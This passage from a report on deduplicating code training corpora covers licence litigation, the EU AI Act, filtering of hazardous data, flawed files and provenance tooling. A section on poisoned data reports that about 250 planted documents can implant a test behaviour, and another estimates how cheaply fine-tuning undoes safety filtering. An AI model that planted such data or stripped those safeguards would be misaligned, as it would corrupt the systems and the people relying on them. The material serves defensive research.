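The Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026, but for a different reason. Miller wrote that, on their own account, Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The court did not consider the argument about training because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier. It wrote that their complaint "is not about training. It just isn't" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, whose title misnames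 the court).

The ruling left two breach-of-contract claims before the district court. No court in the case has decided whether the companies broke the programmers' licences or whether training on the code was lawful. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that AI companies should honour the near-universal duty to keep notices intact. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends copyleft licences, warned against reading too much into the decision.

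Supporters of the ruling feared that the programmers' reading would make every resemblance grounds for a legal claim. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief for the defendants, argues in its *Doe v. Github* (2026) that this reading would greatly suppress AI development and use. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the ruling a win for internet users and programmers.

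### Near-copies and edited corpora

Under Tigar's test, renaming one variable could defeat a claim, so a model's near-copies would rarely count, however much of the original they contained. The Ninth Circuit's test depends on whether someone removed the licence information from an existing copy. Similar code without a notice is not enough to prove removal, but, as CCIA acknowledges, the similarity can be circumstantial evidence of it, so a near-copy is not automatically exempt.

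This test could matter more for preparing a corpus than for a model's output. OpenCoder's developers deleted copyright notices from files they already had, which is much closer to removing information from an existing copy. Deleting them would not necessarily break the law, because of the further requirement about infringement. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria rejected a similar claim because he had already found the training to be fair use, so Meta had no infringement to hide by removing the information. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff let the news site The Intercept pursue a claim that OpenAI had removed such information from articles used in training.

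Deduplication is further from the wording of the statute. If the application's developers deleted the parser's GPL notice and a corpus builder keeps only their copy, the builder has discarded a whole file but edited neither. Publishing that copy in a dataset could still fall under the third prohibition, but only if the publisher knew about the removal. Software that links two near-duplicates does not give its operator that knowledge. A publisher who saw that the notice was missing and released the file anyway would be in a weaker position. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

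### Is memorised text a copy?

If a model's parameters contain a copy of a file, distributing the model could count as distributing the file. The file's licence would then matter even if nobody prompted the model to reproduce the file.

The Munich Regional Court accepted the first part of this reasoning in November 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they learn from the training data as a whole. The court held that the lyrics were reproduced in the models' parameters, since simple prompts could make the models output them. It also held that the text-mining exception did not cover memorisation, because storing a whole work goes beyond analysing it. It found OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. This was a first-instance decision, open to appeal.

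A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English judge Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because it did not store them. She later allowed Getty to appeal on this point. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the models in its case could reproduce particular works, while the English judge proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion stored none.

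Neither case concerned code, where the outcome could depend on the length of the prompt. Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce more memorised text when given longer prompts. A court that followed the Munich reasoning would have to decide whether a file counts as stored if the model reproduces it only when prompted with a long excerpt from it. Deduplication would reduce the number of files at risk of being memorised, but would not protect a developer whose model had still memorised an unlicensed file.

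### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed two copyright-related duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. For models put on the market before then, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations against text mining. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. Both duties also apply to providers of open-source models. Publishing a dataset such as The Stack v3 does not by itself make the publisher a model provider.

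Neither duty requires a record for each file. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Providers filling in the European Commission's template name large public datasets and, for material they collected from the web themselves, list the domains that supplied the most content. A provider that crawled millions of repositories could therefore list `github.com` once. If a provider instead used The Stack v3 and named it, readers could look up individual files in the dataset's metadata, but they would not know which copies the provider had dropped before training.

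Reservations can get lost in the same way as licences. Websites often state them in `robots.txt`, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, but a programmer who publishes on GitHub does not control the `robots.txt` for `github.com`. A reservation written in the repository may be left behind when someone copies a file into another project. If it is, and deduplication keeps that copy instead of the original, the corpus has no record of the author's objection.

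## Is the trade-off different when the aim is to filter out dangerous material?

Deduplication keeps one copy from each cluster of duplicates, so it cannot by itself rid a corpus of weapons information, leaked passwords or code with known security flaws. A filter for dangerous material should remove every copy. Separate filters can remove much of the text on a dangerous subject, and models trained without that text do about as well on most other subjects. These filters can often work without information about who wrote a document. Provenance becomes useful when a filter has missed something and developers need to find it.

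### One copy or none

Suppose 400 projects contain the same configuration file with a working password. Near-duplicate removal deletes 399 copies and leaves one in the corpus. A model trained on the corpus is then much less likely to reproduce the password unprompted, but anyone who downloads the corpus can still read it.

Developers therefore add other steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists deduplication as a measure against memorisation and uses separate filters for personal data and sexual content. For The Stack v3's training subset, Hugging Face replaces the names, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords and access keys it finds with placeholders. This can conflict with attribution, because a copyright notice with the name replaced no longer identifies the copyright holder.

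The order of filtering and deduplication matters here too. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of hazardous documents, and one such document exists in ten near-identical copies. If the classifier's errors are independent, filtering first has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of missing at least one copy, and deduplication then keeps one of those missed. Deduplicating first leaves a single copy, which the classifier has a 5% chance of missing. Real classifiers give similar scores to similar texts, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

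A stricter option is to delete the whole cluster if the classifier flags any member. This makes a miss much less likely, but it can delete harmless files, because chaining sometimes puts files with little in common into the same cluster.

### What a single mistake costs

The table compares the two kinds of error for four aims.

| Aim | An unwanted copy stays | A harmless file goes |
|---|---|---|
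| Efficient training and better benchmark scores | The model reads the same code twice | Little is lost if a near-copy remains |
| Correct licensing | It matters if someone distributes the file or a model reproduces it | The corpus loses usable code |
| Keeping out hazardous knowledge | The harm depends on how much related text also stays | The model may lose related harmless knowledge |
| Protecting private data | One copy can do all the harm, for example if a password still works | A placeholder replaces harmless text |

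Mistakes in deduplication do little harm, whether the method misses a duplicate or removes a file that isn't one. Developers can accept a method that misses about half of the pairs exactly at its similarity threshold, because a few extra copies hardly affect a model. Nobody would accept that miss rate in a filter meant to remove working passwords.

The trade-off is less clear for hazardous knowledge, because a model usually learns it from many documents and one missed page may add little. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested the effect of labelling errors by reversing some of their filter's labels, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Even a small rise in the error rate made a fairly accurate filter much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the filter was inaccurate.

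Developers can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, including much that is harmless. Rathi and Radford found that this worked if the model was large enough to learn the harmless subjects from what remained, though the models still did somewhat worse on everything. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

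### How well filtering works

The largest open test of filtering for a dangerous subject is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version deleted every document containing at least two terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

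The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they also made two harder versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The second asked about each possible answer separately, so a model could not compare them. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

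The main training text had already been deduplicated for both the unfiltered model and the filtered ones, so most of the difference between them comes from knowledge that deduplication left in the corpus.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a smaller effect. A classifier scored documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the highest-scoring documents lowered a model's accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper calls this a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25% and the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above that. The unfiltered model's score was already close to guessing, so there was little room for a larger drop.

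Scores for code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered documents from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. The star-filtering experiments lacked this control.

Their work also shows why developers should test a filter by training a model on the filtered data. A large language model with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when the team used it as a second check on flagged documents, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. Real training documents probably differed too much from the artificial ones.

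Filters can also remove only parts of documents. Rathi and Radford compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine, but not in other subjects.

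The nearest parallel to a deduplicated code corpus comes from biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences. Their database groups similar proteins into clusters, and they used one representative from each. The filter removed any representative whose label named a virus. Whether a cluster was represented in the training data therefore depended on one member's label, just as it depends on the surviving file's licence label in a code corpus.

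Removing every sequence labelled as viral took out 0.88% of the sequences. Also removing others that closely resembled them raised this to 4.77% and made the filter stronger. This broadest filter removed 42 times as much data as a narrow one, which took out only sequences from families of viruses that infect humans (0.11%). In models with 650 million parameters, however, it increased the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much as the narrow filter did. The error on other proteins barely changed.

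### What filtering does not change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering is more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, while a model can produce toxic language without any specialised knowledge. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist attempts to restore the unwanted behaviour.

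*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that removing hazardous text is a mistake because a model needs to have seen it to refuse dangerous requests precisely. Its method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training data and teaches the model to refuse under normal conditions. The resulting models kept 93% of the original score on a general knowledge test and did badly on hazardous questions.

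Rathi and Radford's results support part of this objection. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the one trained on document-filtered data refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. But the model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a noticeable rise in other refusals. A precise filter may therefore avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on marked text still acquires the harmful knowledge, so someone may be able to extract it.

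A filtered model can also learn later what it missed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train it further, or fine-tune it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100. For the largest of their own protein models, the cost was under $80, though it rose with model size.

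These estimates assume that an attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining it could be the main obstacle, since the data and questions used in their tests cost more than $200,000 to create. Obtaining code would be much easier, because a file removed from a corpus is often still on GitHub. Filtered models in their experiment could also use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so removing text from a corpus offers little protection if the system can search for that text.

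A newer method makes filtering harder to undo with fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone.

### Known flaws in deduplicated code

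Insecure code is a more ordinary danger in a code corpus. Jahanshahi and Mockus, who traced the origins of files in The Stack v2, also checked the dataset for file versions with known security flaws. They used World of Code to find files that a public project had later updated, and searched the commit message of each update for a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws.

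In the small deduplicated set, 19,944 files had a later version whose commit message cited a security flaw by number. The messages named 6,947 distinct flaws. BigCode could have had many of the newer versions when it released v2 in 2024, since half of all the updates in the study, including those unrelated to security, dated from June 2020 or earlier.

The affected files are only 0.02% of the set, but ordinary bugs are far more common. About 10% of the files had a newer version somewhere, and for 14% of those, or about 1.3 million files, the commit message suggested a bug fix. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of these supposed fixes by hand, and 17 clearly were fixes.

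The count of 19,944 could be too high because one commit often changes several files. In a sample of 83 commits that cited a CVE number, each changed about nine of the dataset's files on average, and the flaw may have been in only one of them. The count could also be too low, because many programmers fix a flaw without citing its number and some flaws remain unfixed. For about 53% of the files in the small set, World of Code contained neither an earlier nor a later version, so their history cannot be used to tell whether the code is safe.

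Nobody has measured how these files affect a model. Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that training on flawed code leads to flawed output, but say that this still needs testing. Only 19,944 of the 87 million files are involved, so a large effect on a model's general habits seems unlikely. Insecure habits are also more like the behaviours that filtering handles badly than like rare facts, because a model can pick them up from ordinary code. A more specific risk is that when a programmer edits an old copy of a library, a model prompted with that code completes it with the flawed function it has memorised.

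### Would keeping the newest copy help?

A security fix often changes only a few lines, so the flawed and corrected versions of a file tend to fall into the same duplicate cluster. The rule for choosing which copy to keep then determines which version stays in the dataset.

Suppose 400 projects contain a library file that was released with a flaw, and only 20 have installed the fix. A rule that keeps one copy at random will keep a flawed copy 95% of the time. The Stack v3's rule keeps the copy from the most-starred project, whether or not that project installed the fix. A rule that keeps the latest version would keep a corrected copy.

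Chopra tested this rule only on the histories of single repositories, where it worked well. Copies in different repositories are harder to put in order. The most recently added copy may contain old code, as when someone pastes a library file from 2019 into a tutorial written in 2025. If the library has since corrected a flaw in that file, sorting by date would keep the flawed copy and drop the corrected one.

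Jahanshahi and Mockus's method avoids this error because World of Code records which version replaced which. A developer can start from any exact copy of the old file and follow the replacements to the newest version, even if those were made in another project. But two projects may have changed the same file in different ways, leaving no single newest version, and an update sometimes introduces a new bug.

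If the corpus contains only flawed copies, no rule for choosing which copy to keep will help. The developer has to either fetch the corrected version from elsewhere or delete the whole cluster, as a safety filter would. Deleting it is reasonable for a file few people need, but for a widely used library it would remove a lot of good code because of a few bad lines.

### Poisoned data

Poisoned data is material that someone plants in a corpus to change how a model behaves, and a small amount can be enough. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to produce a harmless test behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed about the same although the larger models trained on much more text, so a corpus is not safe just because it is very large.

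Near-duplicate removal is a partial defence against planted documents. If they are near-copies of one another, it leaves only one, which is far fewer than 250. It does not remove planted documents that differ from one another or check whether the copy it keeps is harmful. Star filtering is also open to manipulation because people can buy stars. Developers therefore need other checks on what a file contains and where it came from.

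### Tracing a bad source

Suppose a developer learns, a year after releasing a corpus, that one of its repositories contained malicious code. To remove it, the developer has to find every file from that repository and every near-copy of those files in other projects. If models have already been trained on the corpus, the developer also needs to know which ones to check.

A record of each file's repository and commit, like the one in The Stack v3, is enough to answer only the first part. As with opt-outs, a search of the training subset for the repository's name misses any code kept under a more popular project's name. In the full v3 corpus, the developer could use the cluster numbers to find and remove the near-copies.

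Jahanshahi and Mockus, for example, used such records to find the 19,944 flawed files. BigCode had published a hash for each file in The Stack v2, and the two researchers matched these hashes to version histories without having to analyse the code itself. Other researchers could repeat the search whenever programmers publish new fixes. The search would have been much harder if BigCode had released only a block of text with no file boundaries or hashes.

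### Can a safety filter do without provenance?

There is a reasonable case that the trade-off can be different when the aim is to remove dangerous material. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked from a document's text and did not need information about its author. Once a document is removed, its licence no longer matters to anyone training on the corpus. A detailed list of the removed documents could be dangerous, because it would show people where to find them. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they had filtered out, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld both the removed sequences and their trained models.

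This argument applies only to what the filter removes. The rest of the corpus still has licences and authors, and still contains whatever the filter missed. Some filters also need provenance data to work. Maiwald and colleagues could remove viral proteins because their database recorded which organism each sequence came from.

A record of removals also lets other people check whether a filter removed too much. In the final training stage of *Deep Ignorance*, the list of terms alone removed 9.36% of documents. A classifier then labelled almost half of these harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Someone with only the strictly filtered corpus could not have found this out.

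Filtering has greater consequences when many developers use the same public dataset. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people who filter or manipulate public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. The tools that remove weapons information could also remove information about a historical event or a political view. Developers who knew what had been removed could at least decide whether to use the dataset.

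Publishers could reduce the conflict by releasing the filter's rules, how many documents each rule removed and why, while restricting access to the list of removed documents. For code, even a list of file hashes could reveal too much, because anyone can use a Git hash to retrieve the matching file from the Software Heritage archive if it holds a copy.

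## Can a corpus be deduplicated without losing its licence record?

Developers can deduplicate a corpus and still keep the licence record of every copy they collected. They can train a model on one copy of a file and keep a separate list of the others, with the repository and licence of each. Hugging Face publishes much of this information with the full Stack v3, but not with the training subset, and neither release covers copyleft copies. A list of copies doesn't show which one is the original, so developers need dates as well.

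### What The Stack v3 keeps

For each file in the full corpus, Hugging Face gives the path, detected licences and cluster number, and lists every repository that contains exactly the same text. A developer can therefore find any file's exact copies and near-copies and look up each copy's licence.

The training subset leaves out the cluster numbers and the lists of repositories. But Hugging Face includes a hash for each file, which should match the one in the full corpus, so a developer can use it to look up the missing information in the full corpus.

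Both releases exclude copyleft copies and seem to keep no record of them. The full corpus lists 43.9 billion files, of which 28.3 billion are "stubs", entries without text. The documentation describes stubs for files that the crawler did not capture, such as binary or very large files, and for files in unrecognised formats. These two groups account for all 28.3 billion stubs, so none are left for copyleft files.

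BigCode kept a fuller record of the first version but has not made it public. According to a case study in The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, only the project's stewards can access the original 102 TB. BigCode keeps it partly so they can look up licences and trace where code came from.

### Listing every copy

A cluster manifest lists every file in every duplicate cluster, with its repository, commit and licence. For the manifest to include copyleft files, developers have to form the clusters before they apply the licence filter. They can then save the manifest, remove the files they don't want to train on, and keep one of the remaining copies in each cluster. The manifest can identify a GPL file by its hash and location without including any of its code.

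The extra computation and storage would be modest. Hugging Face had already downloaded the copyleft files and detected their licences, so it would only have needed to add them to the near-duplicate search. The full corpus has about 15.6 billion files with text. Storing a 20-byte hash, two 8-byte numbers for the repository and cluster, and a 2-byte licence code for each file would take about 0.6 TB before compression, or 4% of the size of the training subset. File paths and copyleft files would add to this.

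Some deduplication methods cannot produce a manifest because they don't identify the document that a duplicate matches. For the Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed and public-domain text, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. They used a Bloom filter, a memory-saving structure that can show whether a sequence has probably appeared before, but not in which document.

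A manifest is also only as accurate as the clusters it lists. Chaining can put a file in the same cluster as a retained copy that it doesn't closely resemble, so each entry should include the similarity between the two. Copies with renamed variables may be missing from the cluster. In *SWHForest*, Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) searched 52.1 million files from a subset of The Stack v2 for functions and classes with the same structure. They examined the structures that recurred more than 100 times in a sample of 100,000 Python and JavaScript files. About 73% of the functions and classes with these structures differed from others in their group in names or fixed values, and 88% of those had a 5-gram similarity below 0.7 to every other member.

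The team checked 60 non-identical pairs by hand and all were boilerplate, so most such matches probably don't matter for licensing. But renaming could also hide a copied algorithm.

### Why licence labels need dates

With a manifest, a developer could assign each cluster the strictest licence found on any of its copies. Kandpal and colleagues used a similar rule within repositories, accepting code only if every licence detected in the repository was open. Applying that rule across repositories would exclude every copy of the date parser, because one has a GPL licence.

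It is not obvious which licence is strictest. A file with no licence gives other people fewer rights than a GPL file, so a literal ranking would make "no licence" the strictest label. If one student copied an MIT library without its licence file, the whole cluster would count as unlicensed. Ignoring missing licences would avoid this but give the wrong result if the original author never granted a licence.

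The rule also fails when someone copies a permissively licensed file into a GPL project. Suppose a small library and a text editor contain the same file. The table shows two possible histories.

| | Licence | First commit if the library wrote the file | First commit if the editor wrote the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | MIT | 2015 | 2019 |
| Text editor | GPL | 2019 | 2015 |

Suppose the same file appears in an MIT-licensed library and a GPL-licensed editor. If the library's developers wrote it, the original is still available under the MIT licence, and a permissive corpus can include it. If the editor's developers wrote it, the library's developers have probably relabelled GPL code, and the corpus should exclude it. The licence labels are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on labels will get one of them wrong. Applying the strictest licence found on any copy, for example,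 excludes the file even when the library's developers wrote it.

These mistakes could remove a lot of usable code. In Popescu's study, 6.1% of the files in The Stack v1 had exact copies in GPL or AGPL repositories, and the rule would exclude them all. Jahanshahi and Mockus compared dates for v2 and found that only 0.5% of files had an earlier source with a restrictive licence. The studies used different versions of the dataset and different methods, but the gap suggests that many of the exclusions would be unnecessary.

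Dates don't always identify the right licence. An author may publish a file under the GPL and later release it under the MIT licence as well, but a rule based on the earliest copy would still exclude it. The corpus developer should also keep the library's own version of its MIT file rather than put the library's label on the editor's version, because any improvements by the editor's developers may be available only under the GPL.

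### Finding the earliest copy

Looking up a single hash in World of Code, as Jahanshahi and Mockus did, finds only exact copies. With a manifest, a developer could look up every version in a cluster and take the earliest commit among them. That could lead to the original even if someone had edited the file after copying it. The developer would also see when a file labelled "no licence" came from a permissively licensed project.

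The method depends on World of Code, an archive that held more than 26 billion file versions at the time of the study. Even so, about 2.5% of the files in v2 had no matching commit there. Programmers can also rewrite a repository's history, which may hide part of a file's past.

Tracing files from v3 takes an extra step. Git adds a short header, which includes the file's length, to a file's content before hashing it. BigCode published Git hashes for v2, but Hugging Face describes the v3 hash as a hash of the content alone, so it won't match the hashes in World of Code or Software Heritage. A developer would have to calculate the Git hashes from the text in the full corpus. Some would still not match, because Hugging Face converted all text to one character encoding, which changed the bytes of files that used another. Publishing the original Git hash would have added only 20 bytes per file.

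The repository creation date in v3 is a poor substitute, since a repository created in 2014 may have copied the file in 2024.

### Applying opt-outs to whole clusters

If a programmer opts out, the developers could use a manifest to remove every copy of the programmer's files, including the copies in other people's repositories that opt-outs by repository miss. But this could remove too much. If the owner of a small application opts out, and the application includes a copy of a popular MIT-licensed library, deleting every cluster that contains one of the application's files would also delete the library, even though its authors didn't opt out.

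Under a safer rule, the developers would remove the requester's own copies in every case, and copies elsewhere only if the requester's repository has the earliest known version. Because of chaining, they should also check that each of those copies is similar to the requester's file. They would still have to decide whether to remove copies that others hold under a valid permissive licence. The licence doesn't require removal, but a dataset can have a more generous policy.

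The removal also has to last. If the developers delete a file and its manifest entry, the next crawl may collect another copy. Blocklisting the file's hash would keep out exact copies, and keeping its MinHash signature would catch near-copies.

How developers distribute the corpus affects opt-outs too. For The Stack v2, BigCode published file identifiers, and users downloaded the code separately. Pennino and colleagues similarly publish a list of file identifiers for selections from such datasets, along with the search that produced the list and a checksum that reveals any change to it. They plan to drop withdrawn files from future releases. If the archive also stops supplying a file, people with an old list can no longer download it. The Stack v3 includes the code itself, which is more convenient and doesn't depend on an archive, but an opt-out cannot remove a file from copies that people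 have already downloaded.

### Keeping file headers

A notice at the top of a source file usually stays with the code when someone copies the whole file. Hugging Face could detect more copyleft code by scanning these headers as well as files with names such as `LICENSE`. A full licence scan of billions of files would take a lot of computing time, but a quick search for words such as "copyright" or "GPL" could narrow down the files that need one.

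A drawback of keeping headers in the training text is that models memorise them. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether three open models reproduced their training data. In three of four combinations of model and dataset, a model given no prompt, or a single common word, reproduced about as much training text as one given the start of a training document, or more. Most of the reproduced text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

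Developers could move each file's licence header into a separate field and train only on the code below it. The dataset would still contain the header, and anyone who wanted a model to learn it could put it back.

### Datasets built from open material

Another approach is to start from sources whose licences are easier to trust. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues automatically searched web pages for Creative Commons licences, then checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept 537. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material. They found no reliable way to detect licences automatically, partly because people write vague terms such as "MIT-ish" or combine "all rights reserved" with an open licence.

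In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a multilingual dataset of about two trillion tokens. For older books and newspapers without a reliable rights statement from a library or similar institution, they checked criteria such as the author's lifetime and the date of the work. They accepted some sources that were left out of the Common Pile because of doubts about licensing, including the academic catalogue OpenAlex and a collection of two million YouTube transcripts.

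Common Corpus takes its 283 billion tokens of code from The Stack v1 and v2, filtered to permissive licences, with a link to each original on GitHub. It therefore inherits BigCode's licence errors, as the Common Pile does. Langlais and colleagues found very little duplication in early tests and suggest that this is because large institutions avoid digitising the same texts twice, an explanation that fits books but not code.

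Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma v0.1-1T, a seven-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens from the Common Pile. The table compares it with five older models of similar size, trained on the same number of tokens of mostly unlicensed text, and with Qwen3, which was trained on 36 times as many tokens. The coding scores are pass@10, and the last column averages nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

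| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE | 11.1 | 15.9 | 56.4 |
| LLaMA | 19.9 | 27.9 | 59.9 |
| StableLM | 23.1 | 32.0 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 27.3 | 33.2 | 59.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 27.6 | 33.9 | 59.8 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 36.5 | 35.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.1 |

Comma did better than the five older models at coding and about a point worse than four of them on the other tests. Its weakest results were on tests of everyday common sense, probably because the Common Pile has few personal blogs and hobby sites. The models trained on different mixtures of text and code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of licensing, but it does show that a developer can train a model that is competitive for its size and budget without unlicensed text.

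Kandpal and colleagues started with 4.8 TB of openly licensed code from The Stack v2 and kept only 0.26 TB after selecting languages and filtering for quality, so supply was not the main limit. A developer who discards 95% of the available code could probably apply stricter licence checks and still have enough, unless the checks removed an unusually large share of the best files.

The evidence for Common Corpus is weaker. In a comparison by Kandpal and colleagues, a small model trained on it averaged 37.6 on seven English-language tests, compared with 40.8 for the Common Pile and 43.7 for FineWeb. English tests put a multilingual dataset at a disadvantage. Langlais and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model that nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a multilingual grammar test (79.7% against 79.9%). On two tests of multilingual reasoning, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 53%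 and 54%, while Gemma scored 59% on both. They reported no coding tests.

### Searching for the source of an output

If developers keep the training data, they can search it for text that a model produces. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models. Its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can find a matching passage without reading the whole corpus. The tool selects long and unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens for matches to a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

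The index takes a lot of storage and processor time to build. Barmina and colleagues needed 52 TB of storage and 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to index about six trillion tokens for a similar tool, SimpleTrace. In a test with 360 passages from the training data, SimpleTrace always found the text and retrieved the right source document for 357. The other three passages each appeared in more than ten documents.

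This problem would be common with widely copied code. Suppose that 400 projects contain the same parser. If the index includes every copy, ten copies chosen at random have a 2.5% chance of including the original. If the index covers only the deduplicated corpus, the tool always returns the surviving copy. This is the file the model trained on, but the tool names the wrong author unless the keep rule selected the original.

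A cluster manifest would solve both problems. The tool could find the surviving copy in the smaller, deduplicated index, then use the manifest to list all 400 projects by date.

OLMoTrace also does not match passages across line breaks or full stops, so a copied function would appear as a series of short matches, many of them common lines. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the output.

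A web search can find copies that a corpus never contained or has dropped, but it often finds nothing useful. In a test of *CodeGenLink* on 201 programming tasks, reviewers found a highly relevant link for the generated code in only 37 tasks. The tool identified a licence for 44% of the links it retrieved, and about 93% of these licences were correct for the linked code. However, the linked code may be a relabelled copy.
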